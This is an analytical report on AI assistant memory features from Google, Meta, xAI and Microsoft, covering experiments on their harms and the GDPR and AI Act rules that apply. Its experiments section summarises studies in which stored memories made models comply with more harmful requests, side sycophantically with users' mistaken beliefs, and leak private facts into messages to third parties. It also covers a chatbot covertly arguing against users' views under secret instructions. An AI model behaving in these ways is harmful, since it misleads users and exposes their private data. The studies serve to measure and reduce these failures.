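| Gemini relies too heavily on one interest | A known problem, probably seen in testing, with no rate |
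| Gemini misses corrections, returns and cancellations | Known problems, with no rate or stated origin |
| Gemini avoids proactive assumptions about health | A design aim |
| Gemini shows which sources it used | A design aim, since Google says only that it "will try" |
| Google has increased resistance to prompt injection | A claimed improvement, with no figures |
| Gemini doesn't train directly on the inbox or photo library | A statement of company practice that outsiders can't easily check |

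The aim about health makes sense for e-mail, because an appointment reminder from a neurologist doesn't always show who the patient is. But if Nora asks for a half-marathon plan without mentioning her epilepsy, Gemini may ignore the condition even though her mailbox contains plenty of evidence of it. Gemini can still access health data and will discuss it when a user asks. Claude's default is stricter, because it keeps such information out of memory.

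Google's statement about training is narrower than it sounds. Its launch post says Google trains on "limited info", such as users' prompts and Gemini's responses. Its technical paper also lists "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts". A passage from the neurologist's e-mail could therefore end up in training data if Gemini used it in an answer. Woodward says Google takes steps to filter or obscure personal data in the conversation before training, but gives no figure for how much gets through.

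### Heavy metal tickets for a brother

One of Google's examples shows why some of these errors are hard to avoid. Gemini infers from a receipt for heavy metal tickets in a user's mailbox that the user enjoys heavy metal, and it suggests concerts nearby, but the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother.

The guess isn't a foolish one. Suppose that 10% of users are fans, that 30% of fans buy such tickets in a given year, and that 1% of everyone else buys them as a gift. The chance that a buyer is a fan is then

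(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77.

With these invented numbers, Gemini would be right about three buyers in four. To do better, it would have to find other evidence, such as the brother's birthday in the calendar that week, or ask who the tickets were for. ChatGPT's note "User likes Nirvana" was also a guess, but it was based on the user's own request for music, while a receipt shows only that somebody paid.

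A bad concert suggestion does little harm. The same kind of mistake would be more serious if Nora's brother ordered her epilepsy medication from his account, because Gemini might infer from his emails that he has epilepsy.

Google asks users to correct such mistakes or give the answer a thumbs down. In Woodward's example, a father who has hundreds of photos from a golf course because his son plays there can tell Gemini "I don't like golf". According to the technical paper, corrections don't always work. For example, a user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. A wrong guess is also harder to notice when it removes the best option from a list of hotels than when it is about golf.

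### Information about other people

Some of the ChatGPT memories that Garimella collected identified other people. The share of content that does so must be far higher in a mailbox, where other people wrote most of the messages. Google's examples involve a son, a brother, a former partner and a grandmother. According to the technical paper, Gemini 3 is better than earlier models at "mapping familial relationships", but it may mistake a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend.

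Suppose Nora e-mails a friend about a seizure, and the friend later connects Gmail to Gemini. Gemini can now use her message to answer the friend's questions, and an excerpt could become training data. As with Windows Recall on a friend's computer, Nora can't tell that this is happening or prevent it by changing her own settings. Google's aim about sensitive topics refers to "your health", meaning the user's. Neither the launch post nor the paper says whether Gemini is equally careful about the health of people who write to the user.

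Gemini can combine a message, a photo and a calendar entry into a conclusion that none of them contains, and it may do so while answering a question about something else. The friend could always search their own mail, and few people would object to that, but the friend would have to think of looking. If Gemini's conclusion is wrong, Nora can't correct it.

Google also argues that the data already "lives at Google", so users don't have to send it to another company. This is an advantage over connecting a mailbox to a rival's assistant, but it doesn't protect users if someone breaks into the account, a risk Fortune raised at the launch. An intruder could read the mail anyway, but could find things in it much faster with an assistant that answers questions about all of it.

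### From US subscribers to most of the world

Google first offered Personal Intelligence to US adults who paid for its AI Pro or AI Ultra plans. Woodward wrote that the company was starting with this limited group "to learn". On 17 March, nine weeks later, Google made the feature available nationwide in AI Mode, the chatbot built into Search, and began giving it to free users of the Gemini app and of Gemini in Chrome.

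Google could probably have learned a lot in nine weeks, since subscribers' mailboxes were already full. But Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) says only that people appreciated the tailored help. It gives no error rates and doesn't say whether Google had fixed any of the eight problems from January.

Later that month, Google let users import memories from other assistants. A user pastes a prompt from Google into the other app and copies the resulting summary into Gemini, or uploads a file of old chats. This saves people from starting again, but it can carry over another assistant's mistakes. If ChatGPT has wrongly recorded that Nora likes Nirvana, that note may end up in Gemini without the conversation it came from.

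In April, Google opened Personal Intelligence to paying users around the world, with free users to follow, Android Authority reported. The rollout excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, lists Nigeria as excluded too. Privacy law is the most likely reason for the European exclusions, though the page doesn't give a reason.

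In May, US subscribers began to get Daily Brief, which uses Personal Intelligence to pick out each day's priorities from their mail, calendar and chats. A good daily summary should include an appointment with a neurologist, but that reminder could appear on Nora's screen while a colleague is standing next to her. It wouldn't break Google's rule against proactive assumptions about health, because Gemini would only be repeating what was in the calendar.

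No regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into Personal Intelligence, and no serious incident seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the feature is safe. Google hasn't released Personal Intelligence in Britain or Ireland, where regulators questioned Microsoft about Recall within days. Most of the errors Google predicted are also too small to make the news, even if they happen to millions of people.

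### Mail, photos and advertising

Google promised in June 2017 not to use or scan the contents of consumer Gmail to personalize ads, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Google's privacy policy long said that the company didn't show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception for people who choose to make that content available to other Google services that support personalized ads. The policy gives Personal Intelligence as its example.

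The exception doesn't affect people who never connected these apps. Those who did can review or disconnect them under Search Services Personalization, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026). The setting's name suggests that the change mainly concerns Personal Intelligence in Search rather than the Gemini app. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that data Google has already saved may remain in a user's Search Services History after they disconnect the apps.

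Connecting the apps is still optional. But when someone connected Gmail to AI Mode in March, the policy still ruled out ads based on their mail. They agreed to the connection to get better answers, and it can now help Google choose their ads. The friend's mailbox also contains Nora's message about her seizure, and she never had a choice about either use.

### Meta AI, Grok and Copilot

Meta began adding memory to its assistant, Meta AI, at the end of 2024 and announced it in January 2025 for Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp in the United States and Canada. Meta AI remembers things on request and also picks up details by itself, but only from one-to-one chats, and users can delete its memories. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) also describes using information from Facebook and Instagram. In its example, Meta AI suggests country music tickets based on the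 user's home town, the videos they have watched and a memory that they have a partner and two children. Meta doesn't mention users having to turn any of this on, and RetailWire reported that they couldn't opt out of data sharing between Meta's platforms. The announcement doesn't mention safety testing, but Meta does say in it that it regularly introduces features "to find out what works and what doesn't", which sounds more like testing after launch.

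Elon Musk's company xAI added a memory feature to its chatbot, Grok, in April 2025, a week after ChatGPT got automatic memory. The beta version wasn't available in the EU or the UK, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025). Users could turn it off in the privacy settings, which suggests that it was on by default. xAI's main assurance, in a post quoted by eWeek, was "You can see exactly what Grok knows and choose what to forget." That is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its memory summary, but telling Grok to forget a chat didn't delete the chat from the user's history. xAI doesn't seem to have published any safety tests of the feature.

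Microsoft announced memory for its consumer assistant, Copilot, in April 2025. Microsoft's *Your AI Companion* said that Copilot would remember things "with your permission" and that users could opt out, but described no safety tests. By August 2026, Microsoft was telling users that personalization was on by default wherever it was available, with a notice in their first few conversations. The same help page states that Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data", but then makes the weaker claim that Microsoft designed it not to personalize on certain sensitive topics and has filters for them. It gives no error rate for the filters. Copilot's memory also now draws on more than chats. In February 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft Copilot Usage Data* reported that a setting, on by default, let Copilot use data from Bing, MSN and the Edge browser. In the app Microsoft released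 that August, chats can also affect what Bing and MSN show, for example after a user discusses a holiday. According to the older help page, turning personalization off made Copilot forget its memories, but Microsoft now tells users of the new app that they have to delete saved memories separately.

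## Experiments on how memory changes a model's answers

Outside researchers have measured how often memory makes an answer worse, usually by giving a model the same question with and without stored facts about the user. They mostly can't test the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because programmers who use the models directly don't get those features. Instead, they attach their own memory system or put a list of memories into the model's input. Their results show how models react to remembered facts but are only indirect evidence about the products.

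### Harmless memories and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether harmless facts about a user can weaken a model's refusals. The paper calls this failure intent legitimation, because the model interprets a harmful request as innocent based on stored facts about the user. For example, a model with someone's hiking trips in memory may treat a dangerous question about fire as a question about camping. The memories are true and nobody planted them, so defences against memory poisoning wouldn't help.

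In one test, a model complied with 1.4% of harmful requests without memory and 5.8% when it had memories of an invented user called Audrey. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard list of 520. If the researchers used the whole list, the number of harmful answers rose from about 7 to 30. The test covered only one user and one memory system, so it illustrates the effect but is a weak basis for estimating its usual size.

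Their main benchmark, PS-Bench, is much broader. It has ten invented users with long chat histories about topics such as work, hobbies and plans. Its harmful requests fall into eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. The researchers tested five models with five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request. An automatic judge decided whether each answer gave real help with something harmful.

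| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, depending on the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. The relative increase ranged from 16% for GPT-4o mini with one system to 244% for DeepSeek with another.

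Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, to some users' histories and tested GPT-4o again. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories related to the theme, and in others they stayed level or fell. This partly answers the objection that any extra text in the input might weaken refusals, whatever it contains, because the theme shouldn't have mattered if the amount of text were the cause.

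The researchers also reworded harmful requests to suit each user's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B complied with these about as often as with the originals, but with memory it complied much more often. The largest increase was for Deborah, an invented user who has lost relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. The harmful-answer rate was lowest for Evan, another invented user, whose chats are mostly routine. Two invented users can't show who is most at risk. But the lawsuits against OpenAI also concern people who confided in a chatbot, so a company should include such users in its tests.

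Guo and colleagues' remedy keeps the memories but, before the model answers, looks for any that could make the request seem acceptable and adds a short reminder not to use personal information as a justification. With GPT-4o mini, this cut harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6% with one memory system, from 28.5% to 19.4% with another and from 29.7% to 24.1% with a third. The first two systems answered questions about past conversations about as well as before, but the third's score fell by almost a fifth.

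Two of those rates are lower than the 23.1% that GPT-4o mini scored without memory. The reminder therefore seems to do more than cancel the effect of memory, and it may make the model more cautious in general. The researchers could test this by giving the same reminder to a model without memory. They could also check whether the reminder makes the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

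The paper lists several limits. The experiments tested each harmful request by itself rather than as part of a conversation, used only text, and gave the models no tools. Language models wrote some of the histories and requests. The five models are also old by now, but the newest, DeepSeek V3.2, had the largest increase, so the results show no sign that the problem was going away by itself.

### A stored profile compared with a long conversation

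OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it gave no figures. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real people's chats. The researchers had 38 students at American colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. The students sent 90 messages on average.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In all ten, the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no other text in its input, with a student's whole conversation, and with a short profile that a model had written from that conversation.

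| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the conversation (percentage points) | Change with the profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, so input length can't explain the profile's effect. Length does have some effect, though. Unrelated text as long as the student's conversation raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama. The real conversation added only about 3 points more for Gemini and nothing more for GPT-4.1 Mini.

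The stored facts may not explain the rest, because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the conversation didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They could have checked by testing the profile without the instruction. The cause matters to a company because rewriting an instruction is much easier than rebuilding a memory system.

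The study also had only 38 participants, all students, and only ten conflicts. GPT-5.1, the newest model, showed no clear change with either kind of context, which suggests the effect isn't inevitable.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested newer models and found a large effect again. They had language models write conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief. They then asked a question to which that belief suggests the wrong answer. The model being tested saw either the full earlier conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. Bensal and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got right with no context, and measured

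sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer with context | right answer without context).

GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on 1.1% of science and medical questions when it had the full conversation, and on 2.6–3.7% when it had notes. On moral dilemmas, the rate rose from 5.7% with the full conversation to 18–41% with notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the dilemmas rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0, the worst memory system.

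Mem0's notes on the dilemmas averaged only 47 tokens, yet those one or two sentences did far more damage than the whole conversation, probably because the notes include what the user claimed but leave out the assistant's reply. Suppose Nora says she can skip her epilepsy medication on race day, and the assistant explains why that is dangerous. If the system saves only "Believes it's fine to skip medication on race day", the assistant will start the next chat with a record of her mistake but not the correction.

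The results fit this explanation. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view in the earlier chat (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). With another system, Zep, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction was in the user's own words. Bensal and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell when the memory system used the assistant's messages as well as the user's or summarized the whole exchange, and that it still recalled facts at least as well.

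Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's earlier belief was right and the model's first answer was wrong, notes led the model to the right answer in 72–87% of moral dilemmas and 38–43% of science and medical questions. A model that completely ignored the user's beliefs would lose this benefit.

The 41% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the user in the main test was always wrong about the question the model had to answer next. That must be rare in real life. The effect was also small on questions of fact. A model might reasonably give some weight to a user's values in a moral dilemma, although the researchers chose dilemmas where people mostly agree on the right answer.

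The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models. On 200 questions where a stored belief could bias the answer, the median failure rate was about 97%. GPT-5.2 failed on 59%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on all of them.

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers built and scored the test. They used a search program to find questions that make models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. If each reply fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in three is

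1 − (1 − *p*)³,

which is 87.5% when *p* is only 50%. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but say little about how often users get a sycophantic answer. Failures did fall substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so memory caused many of them.

*PersistBench* also includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using memory. GPT-5.2, the least sycophantic model, failed on 23% of these, compared with 2% for Opus 4.5. To reduce sycophancy, the researchers tried giving models only the memories that closely matched the question. Average sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. This filter would have looked successful in a test that measured only sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) avoids that problem by including cases where the model should use or update a memory, as well as cases where it should ignore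 it.

### Private facts in messages to other people

Mentioning Nora's epilepsy in a cover letter is a different kind of error, because the fact is true but the employer doesn't need to know it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts and around 45 messages to write to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor. The same fact can be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

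To decide which facts belong where, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each pair of fact and message from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned. They scored only the pairs on which all three agreed. Another model then checked which facts appeared in each message. Their main measure is

violation rate = (facts revealed at least once where they don't belong) / (facts that don't belong in at least one message).

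A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it even once, however many times the model handled it correctly. This makes sense for secrets, since Nora can't take the information back from an employer who has read it. It also means that the leak rate can't fall as people use the assistant more. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking into any one message, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

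For GPT-5, the violation rate was 0.1% after one message and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every request five times, it reached 25.1%. A quarter of the facts had therefore leaked at least once, which is very different from a quarter of the messages containing a leak. If all facts were equally likely to leak, five runs should have produced a rate of about

1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 40%.

The lower figure suggests that some facts leak again and again while others hardly ever do.

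Three other models did worse on this measure after five runs, with rates of 44% for Claude Sonnet 4, 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 15%, but it included only 44% of the facts that the messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-5 also leaked less but left out more of what the recipient needed to know.

Models often chose the right subject but shared the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a college's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14% of the financial facts it shouldn't have had. In other examples, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number.

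The exact rates are uncertain. The standard instructions told the model to consider the memories and write a complete message, which may have encouraged it to include too much. GPT-5 labeled which facts were private and was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score. The checker, however, counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so it would have missed strong hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the published data lack many labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that some memories make sense only alongside others. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out pairs whose labels differed across their three viewpoints.

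*PersistBench* reports newer results on a related error, in which a model uses a memory from one part of a user's life to answer a question about another. On these questions, which were again chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 18% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. When the researchers gave the models memories from other test cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of what they had been, so the failures were largely due to the particular memories. The results for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 suggest that a model can avoid this error fairly well, though the task is different from writing to a landlord.

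*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless extra training to make a model more helpful can also make it more likely to reveal remembered facts in the wrong context. A company would therefore need to repeat a disclosure test whenever it changes the model, even if the memory feature stays the same.

A model can also apply a user's stored preferences where they don't belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model holds them back when it writes to someone else. If Nora likes jokes in her training plans, she probably doesn't want them in a letter to her insurer.

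### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also use what an assistant knows about its users to change their opinions. The best evidence on covert persuasion in everyday use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it normally for four weeks, then for an eight-week experiment.

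One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on that question could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

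The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Frequency doesn't fully explain the result, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. The passages on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

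The 21 points may overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation, because the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards and didn't run the follow-up survey they had planned. In an earlier trial on the same platform, arguments in favour of social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the end of the study.

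The chatbot used some stored knowledge of its users. The researchers asked people who already used an AI assistant to supply a "handoff document", a summary from that assistant of their preferences and past use, and added it to the chatbot's input. They also used each person's answers to an earlier survey to choose which side the chatbot would argue. But people in all the groups could supply a document, and the secret instructions didn't tell the chatbot to fit its arguments to the individual. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether memory makes persuasion more effective.

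The results give little support to the idea that memory makes a chatbot more persuasive by helping it find more openings, for instance by recording that a user had lost their job. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the chatbot persuaded them no more than it persuaded the bottom third. Memory might instead help a chatbot choose better arguments, which the experiment didn't test. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same persuasive chatbot and turning memory on for only one of them.

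### Five days of advice with and without memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by Google DeepMind, varied a chatbot's memory and measured the effects on people. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had neither.

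The people whose chatbot had memory or a profile noticed that it knew more about them, but they didn't feel closer to it than the third group did. They also didn't accept more impossible suggestions, report more intimate conversations or regret more of what they had shared. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, so it probably came from repeated use rather than memory.

The number of personal details in people's messages grew slightly faster when the chatbot had memory, although people didn't report sharing more. They also accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions that a chatbot with memory made in a final task. These were exploratory results among many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

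On the first day, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalization, even though the chatbot had no stored facts about them yet. The researchers think the difference may be due to the chatbot's instructions to personalize its answers, which were already in place. Like the sycophancy results from Jain and colleagues, this suggests that a test of memory should measure the effect of the stored facts separately from the effect of the instructions that come with them.

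Google has an interest in finding that personalization is harmless, but the researchers registered their main measures in advance, which made it harder for them to pick convenient results. They designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also can't show what happens over months or to people in a crisis. The researchers had told the chatbot not to heighten the emotion in a conversation, but a commercial assistant might heighten it.

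### How strong the evidence is

Memory's effect on sycophancy has the best support. Three groups found it using different methods, and one group used real people's chats. It appeared in models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its size is much less certain, because it depends on the model, the question and how the system writes its notes.

Misplaced disclosure is also a well-established problem. *CIMemories* and *PersistBench* both found it, as did Al-Tawaha and colleagues in their experiment with office assistants. The figures for messages to other people come mainly from *CIMemories*, which tested no model newer than GPT-5, and newer models may do considerably better.

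The evidence for intent legitimation comes from one study, mostly of models that are now old. The increase was consistent enough that a company should test for it, but the rates in current assistants may differ. The finding that memory doesn't make people feel closer to a chatbot also comes from a single study, which lasted only five days. The persuasion experiment used a fairly recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, for some conversations, but it provides no evidence about the effects of memory.

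The figures on refusals, sycophancy and disclosure all come from models older than GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The companies could update these figures fairly easily by running the same tests on their current models with their own memory features turned on.

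## What the law requires before a memory feature is released

No law in force appears to require companies to run experiments like these before releasing a memory feature to adults. European and British law does require a written privacy assessment, and from July 2027 California will require a broader assessment for chatbots that children can use.

### When a company has to write a DPIA

Article 35 of the EU's GDPR (Regulation 2016/679) requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The article gives large-scale use of health data and other special categories of data as an example.

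A memory feature may store sensitive data, including health data, even if the company doesn't intend it to. In the audit of ChatGPT's saved memories, about 35 of the 65 people with entries had something sensitive stored. If the rate among ordinary European users were a tenth of that, a feature with a million such users would still hold sensitive notes on more than 50,000 of them.

A memory feature can require a DPIA for reasons other than health data. European regulators use nine warning signs and generally expect a DPIA when two are present. Profiling users from years of chats has at least four, because it evaluates people, uses highly personal material, covers a huge number of people and relies on new technology. A company that does this would probably struggle to argue that it doesn't need a DPIA.

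The GDPR lists what the document must contain:

| Required content | What it means for a profile inferred from chats |
|---|---|
| A description of the processing and its purposes | Which chats the background program reads, what it infers and how long the company keeps the result |
| An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Why a less intrusive design, such as notes saved on request, wouldn't be enough |
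| An assessment of the risks to people | How a diagnosis could end up in a letter to an employer, or a thief could get the whole profile |
| The measures planned against those risks | Filters, defaults, encryption and deletion that reaches derived text |

The requirement in the second row is probably the most demanding, since the company has to justify choosing its design over simpler ones. The third is less demanding than it sounds, because the GDPR doesn't require an error rate. A company could write that it steers its model away from health details, as OpenAI told users in 2024, without measuring how often the steering fails.

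### Who sees the assessment

The company must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask for users' views "where appropriate". It doesn't have to publish the DPIA. No company whose launch is described here seems to have published one for its memory feature, so outsiders can't tell what the assessments contained.

A regulator can demand to see the impact assessment, but the company has to submit it before launch only if it shows a high risk that the company can't sufficiently reduce. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complicated cases, and it can forbid the processing. Under the British version of the rule, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, the company must consult the Information Commissioner instead.

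This is the closest thing in data protection law to a test that can block a launch, but the company itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If it decides they are, it can launch the next day, whereas admitting doubt could delay the launch by three months.

A company that skips the DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators enforce this duty. The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026) describes an Italian decision against a university that recorded attendance with biometric data from more than 450 trainees per lecture. After the university had already collected the data, the regulator faulted it for, among other things, deploying the system without first completing a DPIA.

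The duty also continues after launch. The British text reproduced in Eduverse's *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* and the EU text both require companies to review the processing at least when the risk changes. OpenAI's 2026 rebuild and Anthropic's decision to share project memory with ordinary chats both seem to change the risk.

### Nora's epilepsy under the GDPR

Suppose Nora lives in France and a background program has written "runner with epilepsy" in her profile. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer chatbot the realistic exception is explicit consent. Nora mentioned her epilepsy to get a training plan, which isn't obviously explicit consent to a lasting profile. A notice that lets her choose whether the assistant remembers sensitive topics, like Claude's, comes much closer to explicit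 consent.

A note that Nora sees Dr Khan at the neurology clinic may count as health data even if it leaves out the word "epilepsy". In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if they reveal something sensitive indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to get it. Google would therefore struggle to argue that Article 9 didn't cover a wrong guess by Gemini that Nora's brother has epilepsy.

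Companies can fairly reply that this broad reading of the rule covers almost any detailed profile. The EU may yet change the GDPR, but as of July 2026 a proposal to amend it still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

If Nora asks for a copy of her data, the company normally has a month to supply it. The copy should include what the company has inferred about her, so a memory summary that leaves things out isn't a full answer. If she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data, it must erase the data, including her remark and any text derived from it. The experiments on deletion showed that a company needs to plan for this before launch.

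The law is harder to apply to her friend's mailbox, because Nora never agreed to let an assistant read her e-mail there. The GDPR exempts what people do in their private lives, which probably covers the friend, but it doesn't exempt the company that supplies the assistant.

Article 25 of the GDPR also requires data protection by default, which means a company's default settings should allow only the processing necessary for each specific purpose. This doesn't clearly require memory to start switched off, because the company can define the purpose as a personalised assistant and call memory necessary for it. The consent rule is stricter, since a setting that was already on isn't evidence that anyone agreed. Breaking the rules on sensitive data, access or erasure can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, twice the maximum for a missing DPIA.

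### One launch with two defaults

These rules can affect where a memory feature launches. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's chat-history memory in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said it wasn't coming to the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK or Switzerland, as BGR's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember All Of Your Old Conversations* reported. The company said those places required additional regulatory reviews, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*.

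The difference remained when free users got the lighter version in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that people in the European countries would see a prompt first, while the feature came on automatically for anyone elsewhere who had memory turned on. Those users elsewhere therefore had to find a setting to avoid the feature instead of being asked to agree to it.

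Law is the most likely reason for the regional difference, although OpenAI didn't mention that difference in its own announcement. But the law seems to have changed only how European subscribers turned the feature on and when they got it, after a four-week wait. OpenAI hasn't said what the reviews examined or whether they led to any change in how memory works, and nothing suggests that Europeans got a better-tested product.

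The delays in Europe have continued. According to its release notes, OpenAI began the June 2026 memory rebuild with US subscribers. That September, it gave Pro subscribers "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, but not in the EEA, the UK or Switzerland. In effect, American users often go first in an unplanned staged rollout, which benefits Europeans only if the company measures how the features affect American users.

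### What regulators have said about assistants

No European regulator appears to have issued a decision on the memory feature of a general-purpose assistant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has published closely related guidance in *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025). It includes worked examples of risk assessments, one of them for an assistant that manages a user's travel and schedule. A company could use that example as a model for assessing an assistant with memory.

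Guidance in 2026 has concentrated on agents. Spain's regulator published detailed advice in February. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the risks covered in that advice include prompt injection and poor control over access to user data, both of which also matter for memory. The Dutch regulator warned organisations about autonomous agents the same month. In June, the consultancy TechGDPR summarised guidance on chat data that calls for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) beforehand and compliance from the design phase.

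The European Data Protection Supervisor also revised its advice on generative AI in October 2025, but that advice is only for the EU's own institutions (EDPS, 2025). The European Data Protection Board has promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how data protection law and the AI Act interact (EDPB, 2026).

### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act requires the most testing for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. It doesn't class everyday assistants as high-risk, with or without memory.

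The 2026 amendment therefore changes little for memory features. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also adds prohibitions, but these concern sexually explicit deepfakes rather than memory.

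The Act's older bans on manipulation and exploitation could apply to memory features in an extreme case. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot designed to use a remembered bereavement to sell someone a worthless investment would probably break the law. Accidental sycophancy is much harder to cover, because the first ban requires a purposeful technique, the second requires exploitation, and both require actual or likely significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, but neither ban requires testing beforehand.

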